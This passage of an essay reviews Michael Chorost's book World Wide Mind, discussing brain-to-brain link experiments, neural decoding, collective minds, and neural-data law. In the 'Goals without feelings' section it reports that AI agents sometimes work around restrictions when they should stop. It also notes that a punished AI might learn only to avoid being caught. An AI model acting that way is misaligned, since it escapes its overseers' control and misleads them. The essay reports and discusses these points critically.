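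This result partly supports Chorost, since the researchers reactivated an animal's own representation without understanding its code, as he wants a rig to do. But the mouse evidently could not tell that part of the memory was artificial. A rig could label each incoming perception with a particular tone or tingle, and a user might learn to recognise the label as reliably as Chorost learned to recognise speech. A month later, though, the user might remember the perception but not the label, because people often remember a fact and forget where they got it.

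The sender's brain is a further source of error, since a rig can transmit only what that brain registers. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A camera on the viewer's head would have recorded the gorilla, but a rig looking for active concepts would probably have missed it. A rig would also transmit mistakes. If Sarsen took a telephone for a gun, his rig would send GUN, and Vittorio would feel as if he had seen a gun himself. Chorost can fairly answer that a friend wants to know what someone noticed and felt, which no camera records, but relying on such perceptions would be worrying for armed police.

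### The first linked brains

Two years after the book came out, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues at Duke University linked the brains of two rats. In one test, one rat was in North Carolina and the other in Brazil. They published the work on 28 February 2013, according to Duke Health, and within weeks Chorost was citing it as an early step towards connecting people's brains.

In the main task, a light told the first rat which of two levers would earn a reward. A computer turned the activity of that rat's motor cortex into electrical pulses in the motor cortex of a second rat, which saw both lights flash and so had only the pulses to guide it. Whenever the second rat chose correctly, the first got an extra reward. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Brain-to-Brain Communication Is No Longer Unthinkable* (2015) explains that this reinforced the brain activity the computer was sampling, and that both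 animals became faster and more accurate. In another version, the first rat used its sense of touch. The second was right 60 or 70 per cent of the time, according to the magazine, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The effect is real, but it transmits very little information. A choice between two levers that is right 70 per cent of the time conveys only about 0.12 bits, so sending the 14 bits of CAT this way would take at least 118 trials. Scientific American's *Brain to Brain* quotes the brain-implant researcher Andrew Schwartz, who called the study "a very simple demonstration of binary detection and binary decision-making". He wanted to see a continuous range of values pass between the animals. The researchers had also trained the second rat to associate pulses with a lever, and nothing suggests that it shared what the first rat saw or felt.

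A different rat experiment comes closer to sending a memory. According to Smithsonian magazine, researchers recorded the brain activity that accompanied a learned behaviour in one rat and delivered it to another, using a technique Theodore Berger had developed for the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories. The second rat then learned the task much faster than usual. This suggests that some patterns of brain activity may be useful in another brain even without a personal dictionary of the kind Chorost proposes, although the experiment involved only one task and laboratory rats with similar lives.

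The first link between two people followed in August 2013, when Rajesh Rao sent a signal from his brain to that of his colleague Andrea Stocco at the University of Washington, using only equipment outside the skull. In a study published in 2014, their group tested three pairs of people with a simple shooting game. The sender watched the screen and imagined moving a hand when it was time to fire. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp, detected the imagined movement, and a magnetic pulse over the receiver's motor cortex made the receiver's hand press the button. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 83 per cent across the pairs. Rao told a journalist that he could not make Stocco play the piano with the equipment they were using at the time.

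Also in 2014, a team based in Barcelona reported sending the word "hola" from a volunteer in India to another in France. They turned the letters into ones and zeros, and the receiver reported whether each magnetic pulse produced a flash of light in his vision. The team repeated every bit to guard against errors, which brought the word to 140 bits, sent at about two bits per minute. Computers emailed the data from India to France.

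Rao and Stocco next used flashes in a guessing game. The person answering looked at one light, which flickered 13 times a second, for yes, or another, which flickered 12 times a second, for no. A "yes" produced a flash in the questioner's vision. The questioners identified the right object in 72 per cent of real games and 18 per cent of sham ones.

Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* describes their group's BrainNet experiment, published in 2019, which linked three people in separate rooms. Two senders could see where a falling block had to fit in a game like Tetris. The third person could not, and had to decide whether to rotate the block from a signal that was again only one flash or none. Five groups averaged 81 per cent accuracy. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's signals, the receivers learned to give more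 weight to the other sender.

All these people knew what the flashes meant because someone had told them in words. Chorost's proposal requires the signal to evoke the concept directly, which none of the human experiments attempted. Their flashes avoided the confabulation problem because they looked too unlike anything in the room to be mistaken for an ordinary perception, but a better link would lose that protection.

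### Reading meaning from the brain

Reading from the brain has progressed much faster than writing to it. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that an implant let a man with ALS communicate by trying to speak, with 97.5 per cent of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. A year later Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues reported in *Cell* on four people with severe paralysis who only imagined speaking. The best accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size was 74 per cent. The researchers could also detect some of the numbers that participants counted silently without being asked to use inner speech.

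These implants read from the motor cortex and pick up the sounds of words, so they depend on language. Chorost's system would have to recognise what someone was seeing before they had put it into words. Tomoyasu Horikawa came closer to this in *Science Advances* in 2025. Six volunteers watched short video clips in a brain scanner, and his software wrote descriptions of the clips from their brain activity. The descriptions were good enough to pick out the right clip from 100 candidates about half the time. The method also worked when the volunteers remembered a clip, though less accurately.

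The most direct test of Chorost's central assumption is whether a decoder trained on one brain works on another. James Haxby and colleagues published early evidence in 2011, the year the book came out. They scanned people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and found a mathematical transformation that lined up each viewer's responses with everyone else's. They could then use other viewers' responses to identify which part of the film a person was watching with about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 32 per cent when they matched the brains by anatomy alone.

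Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth applied a similar idea to language. Their 2023 decoder produced a loose paraphrase of a story someone was hearing, but it needed about 16 hours of scans from that person and worked badly on anybody else. In 2025 they reported in *Current Biology* that they could adapt a decoder to a new person with about 70 minutes of scanning, even if that person only watched silent films during the scans. When a woman in one story said she was a waitress in an ice cream parlour and knew it wasn't where she wanted to be, the decoder produced a sentence about having a boring job and taking orders.

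This strongly supports Chorost's view that people share concepts despite their different wiring. If software can line up two people's responses, a rig might improve on his three-letter codes by sending a position in a shared space of meanings, such as a point near "cat", "asleep" and "orange". For now, the decoders depend on a room-sized scanner whose signal lags several seconds behind brain activity.

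### Writing it into another brain

Smithsonian magazine wrote in 2015 that the harder half of the problem is getting a signal to the right neurons among some 86 billion. The magnetic pulses in Rao's experiments affect an area almost half an inch across. Implanted electrodes are far more precise, but according to National Geographic, engineers "would have to plaster the whole brain with them".

Surgeons have known for decades that stimulating the brain with electricity can evoke a memory. Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobes of 520 epilepsy patients who were awake during surgery, and 40 of them reported hearing voices or music, or reliving a scene. He could not choose what they would experience.

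Researchers have more control in mice. In 2019 James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues trained mice to respond to stripes of a particular orientation. When they used light to activate a small group of neurons that normally responded to those stripes, the mice behaved as though they had seen the stripes. This is the receiving half of the cat example on a very small scale, with stripes in place of a cat.

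The nearest human equivalent is a 2024 study by Brent Roeder, Robert Hampson and colleagues of 14 people with epilepsy. For each person, the researchers calculated patterns of stimulation for categories of picture such as animals, buildings and tools, and delivered them to the hippocampus while the person looked at pictures. Memory for the pictures changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of person and category, sometimes for the worse. The researchers were trying to strengthen the memory of a picture already on the screen, whereas a rig that received the code CAT would have to produce the perception of a cat without a picture.

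## Whether linked brains would form a collective mind, and who would control it

Chorost expects that linking many people's brains to one another and to the Internet would do more than let individuals share what they see. In *Michael Chorost explores the WORLD WIDE MIND*, a video his publisher made in February 2011, he predicts a global intelligence with "an intentionality and a consciousness of its own". He seems to mean that it would have its own aims as well as its own awareness.

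### From a network to a mind

Chorost begins by rejecting the science-fiction idea that the Internet will one day wake up by itself, which he compares to expecting a heap of transistors to turn into a radio. The Internet moves and stores information, but it has no goals and isn't aware of any of that information, and he doesn't think making it bigger would change that. People, by contrast, are aware of themselves, want things, and have bodies that get hungry and hurt. If people and the Internet joined physically, he argues, the combination would contain "the seed of an intelligence" that neither has alone. This is a more cautious claim than saying that the combination would be a conscious global being. *Humanity + Machines + Internet*, a notice the Institute for the Future published on the day the book went on sale, lists both claims among his main points without remarking on the difference.

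The radio comparison also weakens Chorost's argument. Transistors become a radio when someone connects them according to a circuit diagram, and speeding up the connections in a heap of transistors would not make it a radio. The brain's wiring evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody has a diagram for wiring people into a larger mind, and Chorost's rigs would only pass perceptions and feelings between them.

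He also argues that no member could grasp the collective mind, just as no ant grasps what its colony is doing, although people might notice signs of it. Ant colonies have abilities that individual ants lack. In 2012 Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in *Current Biology* that lone ants and whole colonies chose equally well between two possible nests. When there were eight to choose from, lone ants were more likely to settle on a poor one, while colonies still chose well. No ant in a colony has to compare all eight, because each visits only a few and recruits others more eagerly to a good one.

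Human groups show something similar. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and the intelligence of individual members explained little of the difference between groups. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, which suggests sharing feelings might well make a group cleverer. But the people in these groups only talked to each other, and the ants mostly touched antennae. Collective intelligence evidently doesn't need a physical link, and nothing in either study suggests the groups were conscious.

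Philosophers disagree about whether a group could be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if consciousness is only a matter of how a physical system processes information and responds to the world, then the United States is probably already conscious. Most people find that conclusion absurd. But if Schwitzgebel is right, a collective mind does not need the implants Chorost proposes. Otherwise, Chorost has to explain what a brain-to-brain link would add that phones and conversation do not.

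Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers one answer to whether linked brains would form a collective mind. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and that two overlapping systems cannot both be conscious. Christof Koch, who supports the theory, has imagined engineers adding more and more connections between two brains. At first there would be two minds exchanging signals, but past some threshold both would abruptly vanish and a single mind would replace them. According to the theory, then, a collective mind could not exist alongside the individual minds of the people linked. The theory is very controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

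The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006, are the one real case of two linked human brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family says that each can see through the other's eyes. Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in May 2011, three months after Chorost's book came out, that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana didn't, and that Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. Researchers have published very little formal testing of the twins, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The twins seem to share sensations much as Chorost hopes while having different tastes and personalities, and nobody has reported signs of a third mind.

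Behaviour that serves an aim none of the members has might be a sign of a collective mind, but people already produce outcomes that none of them wants. In a bank run, depositors who would all like the bank to survive destroy it by withdrawing their money, and nobody concludes that the crowd wanted the bank to fail. If members can't understand a collective mind, they will find it very hard to distinguish it from an ordinary side effect of many people acting at once.

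### Google as a forebrain

Chorost thinks parts of the future mind are already visible online. He writes that Google is the centre of that mind's "nascent forebrain, hippocampus, and long-term declarative memory store" (declarative memory is memory for facts and events). He compares blogs to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotional reactions.

These comparisons are inconsistent. The forebrain makes up most of the brain and contains the hippocampus and the amygdala, so Google would be both the whole and one of its parts, and blogs would be another part of Google. The Internet's role also changes, because here it supplies the organs of a mind, while in the first chapter it is the basis for an electronic corpus callosum connecting minds.

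Chorost compares PageRank, the method Google used to order its search results, to Hebbian learning, one way that brains store memories. In Hebbian learning, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. Similarly, he argues, a highly ranked page gets more visitors, which raises its rank further, until the page is in effect part of a collective long-term memory.

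The version of PageRank that Google's founders published counted links, not visits. Each page divided its score among the pages it linked to, so a page ranked highly if other highly ranked pages linked to it. Visitors could raise a page's rank only by linking to it from their own pages. Some do, so Chorost's feedback loop is real, but it reinforces popularity. A brain also learns from its errors, as when someone reaches for a cup and misses, whereas nothing in PageRank corrects a page that is popular but false.

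Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, objects that Google's ranking process is "anything but unbiased". Companies pay consultants to push their pages up the rankings. Since December 2009, she adds, Google has tailored each person's results to what it knows about them, so two people who search for the same thing may see different pages. This is a serious problem for the analogy with a collective memory, which would give everyone the same answer.

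Her evidence that personalised information divides people is weaker. She cites a study in which the share of Republicans who said the planet had begun to warm fell from 49 to 29 per cent between 2001 and 2010, while the share of Democrats rose from 60 to 70 per cent. She dates the start of personalised search for everyone to the end of that period, so it can't explain most of the change.

### Goals without feelings

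In an April 2016 *Slate* essay, *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve*, Chorost argued that an AI could threaten humanity only if it wanted something, and that wanting requires feeling. He wrote that the computers of the day "can't even want to keep existing". He thought that to produce machines with feelings, people would have to put robots in a "lethally complex" environment that destroyed the ineffective ones and let the successful ones build successors. This prospect didn't alarm him, because people could reward and punish an AI that wanted things, and he expected it to develop a human-like moral sense to survive among them.

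Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, gave this argument as one reason for doubting predictions of an AI catastrophe. *Let artificial intelligence evolve* (2016), a reply on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, accepts that a machine without desires has no reason to take over the world but calls it "dangerously naive" to assume that evolved machines would be moral. The blogger points out that sharks are a great evolutionary success even though some eat their siblings in the womb.

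Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, disputed the first step. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, she gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo played to win because it was programmed to, not because it wanted to. Likewise, a robot told to reach a destination will go around an obstacle without caring whether it arrives. She also doubted that punishment would make an AI behave, since it might learn only to avoid being caught.

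Ten years later the evidence favours Conn. AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and sometimes do things nobody asked for, such as working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Chorost had written that without wanting, "there's no impetus to do anything". Training evidently supplies enough impetus, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including persistence despite obstacles.

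None of this shows that the models want anything in Chorost's sense. A system pursues a goal if it steers towards an outcome and changes course when blocked. To want the outcome, on his definition, it must also feel something about it. A thermostat pursues a temperature in a very simple way, but nobody thinks it feels cold. *Golems, auditors, and AI* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, leaves open whether a language model can want to take over the world or only pretend to. Some scientists share Chorost's view that feelings matter. *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) describes a proposal by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio for robots that must keep their internal state within safe limits, as a body does, and so acquire an equivalent of feeling.

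Chorost's premise that the Internet would not become a mind by itself still holds, because trained models are not the Internet. Engineers build them deliberately and run them on particular computers, and the Internet only carries their messages. But the next step in his argument is now weaker. He needs people to supply the goals that the network lacks, and software can now supply them, so a system of machines could act together without brain implants. If people are still essential to the World Wide Mind, it is because they feel things, and perhaps because they are conscious.

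### The Borg and the individual

Chorost thinks that joining a collective mind would strengthen people's individuality. He expects it to let them specialise, since each could rely on others for what they lacked, and to make them more empathetic. Readers may instead think of the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who wire their captives into a hive and erase their personalities.

The point about specialisation has some merit. The two halves of the brain do somewhat different jobs even though they are densely connected, and people in a trading city can become violin-makers or eye surgeons because others grow their food. But becoming more specialised doesn't necessarily make something more of an individual. A neuron is highly specialised and can't survive by itself, and the workers in most ant species never reproduce. Chorost's own models of collective intelligence are made up of parts with very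 little independence.

Halpern prefers the account of Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and fierce critic of online culture. In her summary, a hive mind "necessarily obviates the individual". People online are often anonymous and unaccountable, so they can easily be cruel. She thinks the comments under almost any article show this. Chorost attributes the same cruelty to the fact that the Internet is not yet part of our bodies and so doesn't let us feel one another's inner lives.

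Halpern calls Lanier's explanation more convincing, and it probably does explain comment sections better. It applies less well to rigs, because two friends who link their brains know who is at the other end, and someone who felt the hurt his insult caused might hesitate to insult his friend again. But if a rig blended the feelings of a million strangers, each would be as anonymous as any commenter. Feeling what others feel also doesn't guarantee kindness, since people overwhelmed by someone's distress often just want to get away from it.

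The physics blog Backreaction also raised the worry that linking people would amplify their cognitive biases. Experiments suggest that this depends on who is linked to whom. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. When the students could see one another's guesses, the guesses moved closer together without becoming more accurate overall, and the students grew more confident. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues tested over a thousand people online and found that seeing others' guesses made the group more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. When everyone saw the guess of one central person, the group's guesses moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

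That result is awkward for Chorost, who puts one company's search engine at the centre of his collective mind. Other people's guesses are also easier to resist than their feelings. A student can see a neighbour's number and ignore it, but someone who suddenly feels a crowd's fear may start to act on it before wondering whether the crowd is right.

### Governments, advertisers and secrets

Chorost mostly dismisses the danger that a government might use the World Wide Mind to control people. Such a government, he writes, would have to be "more ominously totalitarian" than any existing one, except perhaps North Korea's. He adds that the push-pull dynamic, in which two systems drive each other's improvement, tends to eliminate totalitarian societies because they are inefficient in the long run.

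Halpern calls this "stunning political naiveté". She quotes Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, warning that governments, "totalitarian and democratic alike", were monitoring what people did online. Democratic governments could therefore misuse the technology too, not only regimes like North Korea's.

History also offers little support for Chorost's argument. The Soviet Union did collapse, but only after 69 years, and North Korea has now lasted longer than that. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Few of those autocracies are totalitarian, but the figures are hard to reconcile with steady selection for freedom.

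A deeper flaw in his argument is that rigs could remove the inefficiency he relies on. Dictatorships are wasteful partly because frightened people hide what they think, so their rulers have to pay others to find out. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. An implant that automatically reported anger or disloyalty would do much of this work for almost nothing.

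A blogger who reviewed Chorost's book in 2013 imagines fast-food chains using the link to send people ideas of hamburgers and milkshakes, and asks what a government might send. The reviewer says Chorost gives such questions only a couple of pages in his last chapter (pp. 196–8), "too little too late". Halpern wonders whether our thoughts will have corporate sponsors. By her count, about 500 companies were already tracking people around the Internet in 2011, and marketers were compiling "persuasion profiles" that recorded which kinds of pitch worked on each person.

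Chorost's method of sending concepts makes this worry worse. A rig that can receive the concept CAT can also receive HAMBURGER, which would call up the owner's own memory of a hamburger. An advertisement sent this way might feel like an appetite, making it harder to recognise than an advertisement on a screen, and the person could readily invent a reason for having that appetite.

Secrets would be harder to keep too, although researchers have found some defences. In 2023 Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth showed that people could defeat their brain-scan decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Nobody with a rig could keep that up all day. The 2025 study of inner speech by Erin Kunz and colleagues tested a better safeguard, in which the implant would start decoding only after its user thought a password, "chitty chitty bang bang". It recognised the phrase more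 than 98 per cent of the time. This protects people from accidental leaks, but not from the company that makes the implant, which also writes the software that checks the password.

### Laws on neural data

When the book came out, no country had a law written specifically for data from the brain. Chile passed the first in 2021, a constitutional amendment protecting brain activity and the information derived from it. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought an Emotiv headset.

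In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it would not cover a company that only wanted to know its customers' moods. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their neural data, but the business doesn't have to ask them first. Montana requires consent, and so does Connecticut, whose law took effect on 1 July 2026. In September 2025, three senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data.

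The broadest international standard is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. It also advises against non-therapeutic use in children, which would rule out the group that Clausen thought most likely to adopt Chorost's implants. But the Recommendation is not binding, so each country decides whether and how to apply it.

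The four state laws also have no specific rules about what a company may send into a brain through a rig. They restrict only what companies may do with information taken from one. A hamburger chain that paid the maker of the rig to transmit HAMBURGER at lunchtime, but never collected customers' neural data, would face little legal risk under these laws.
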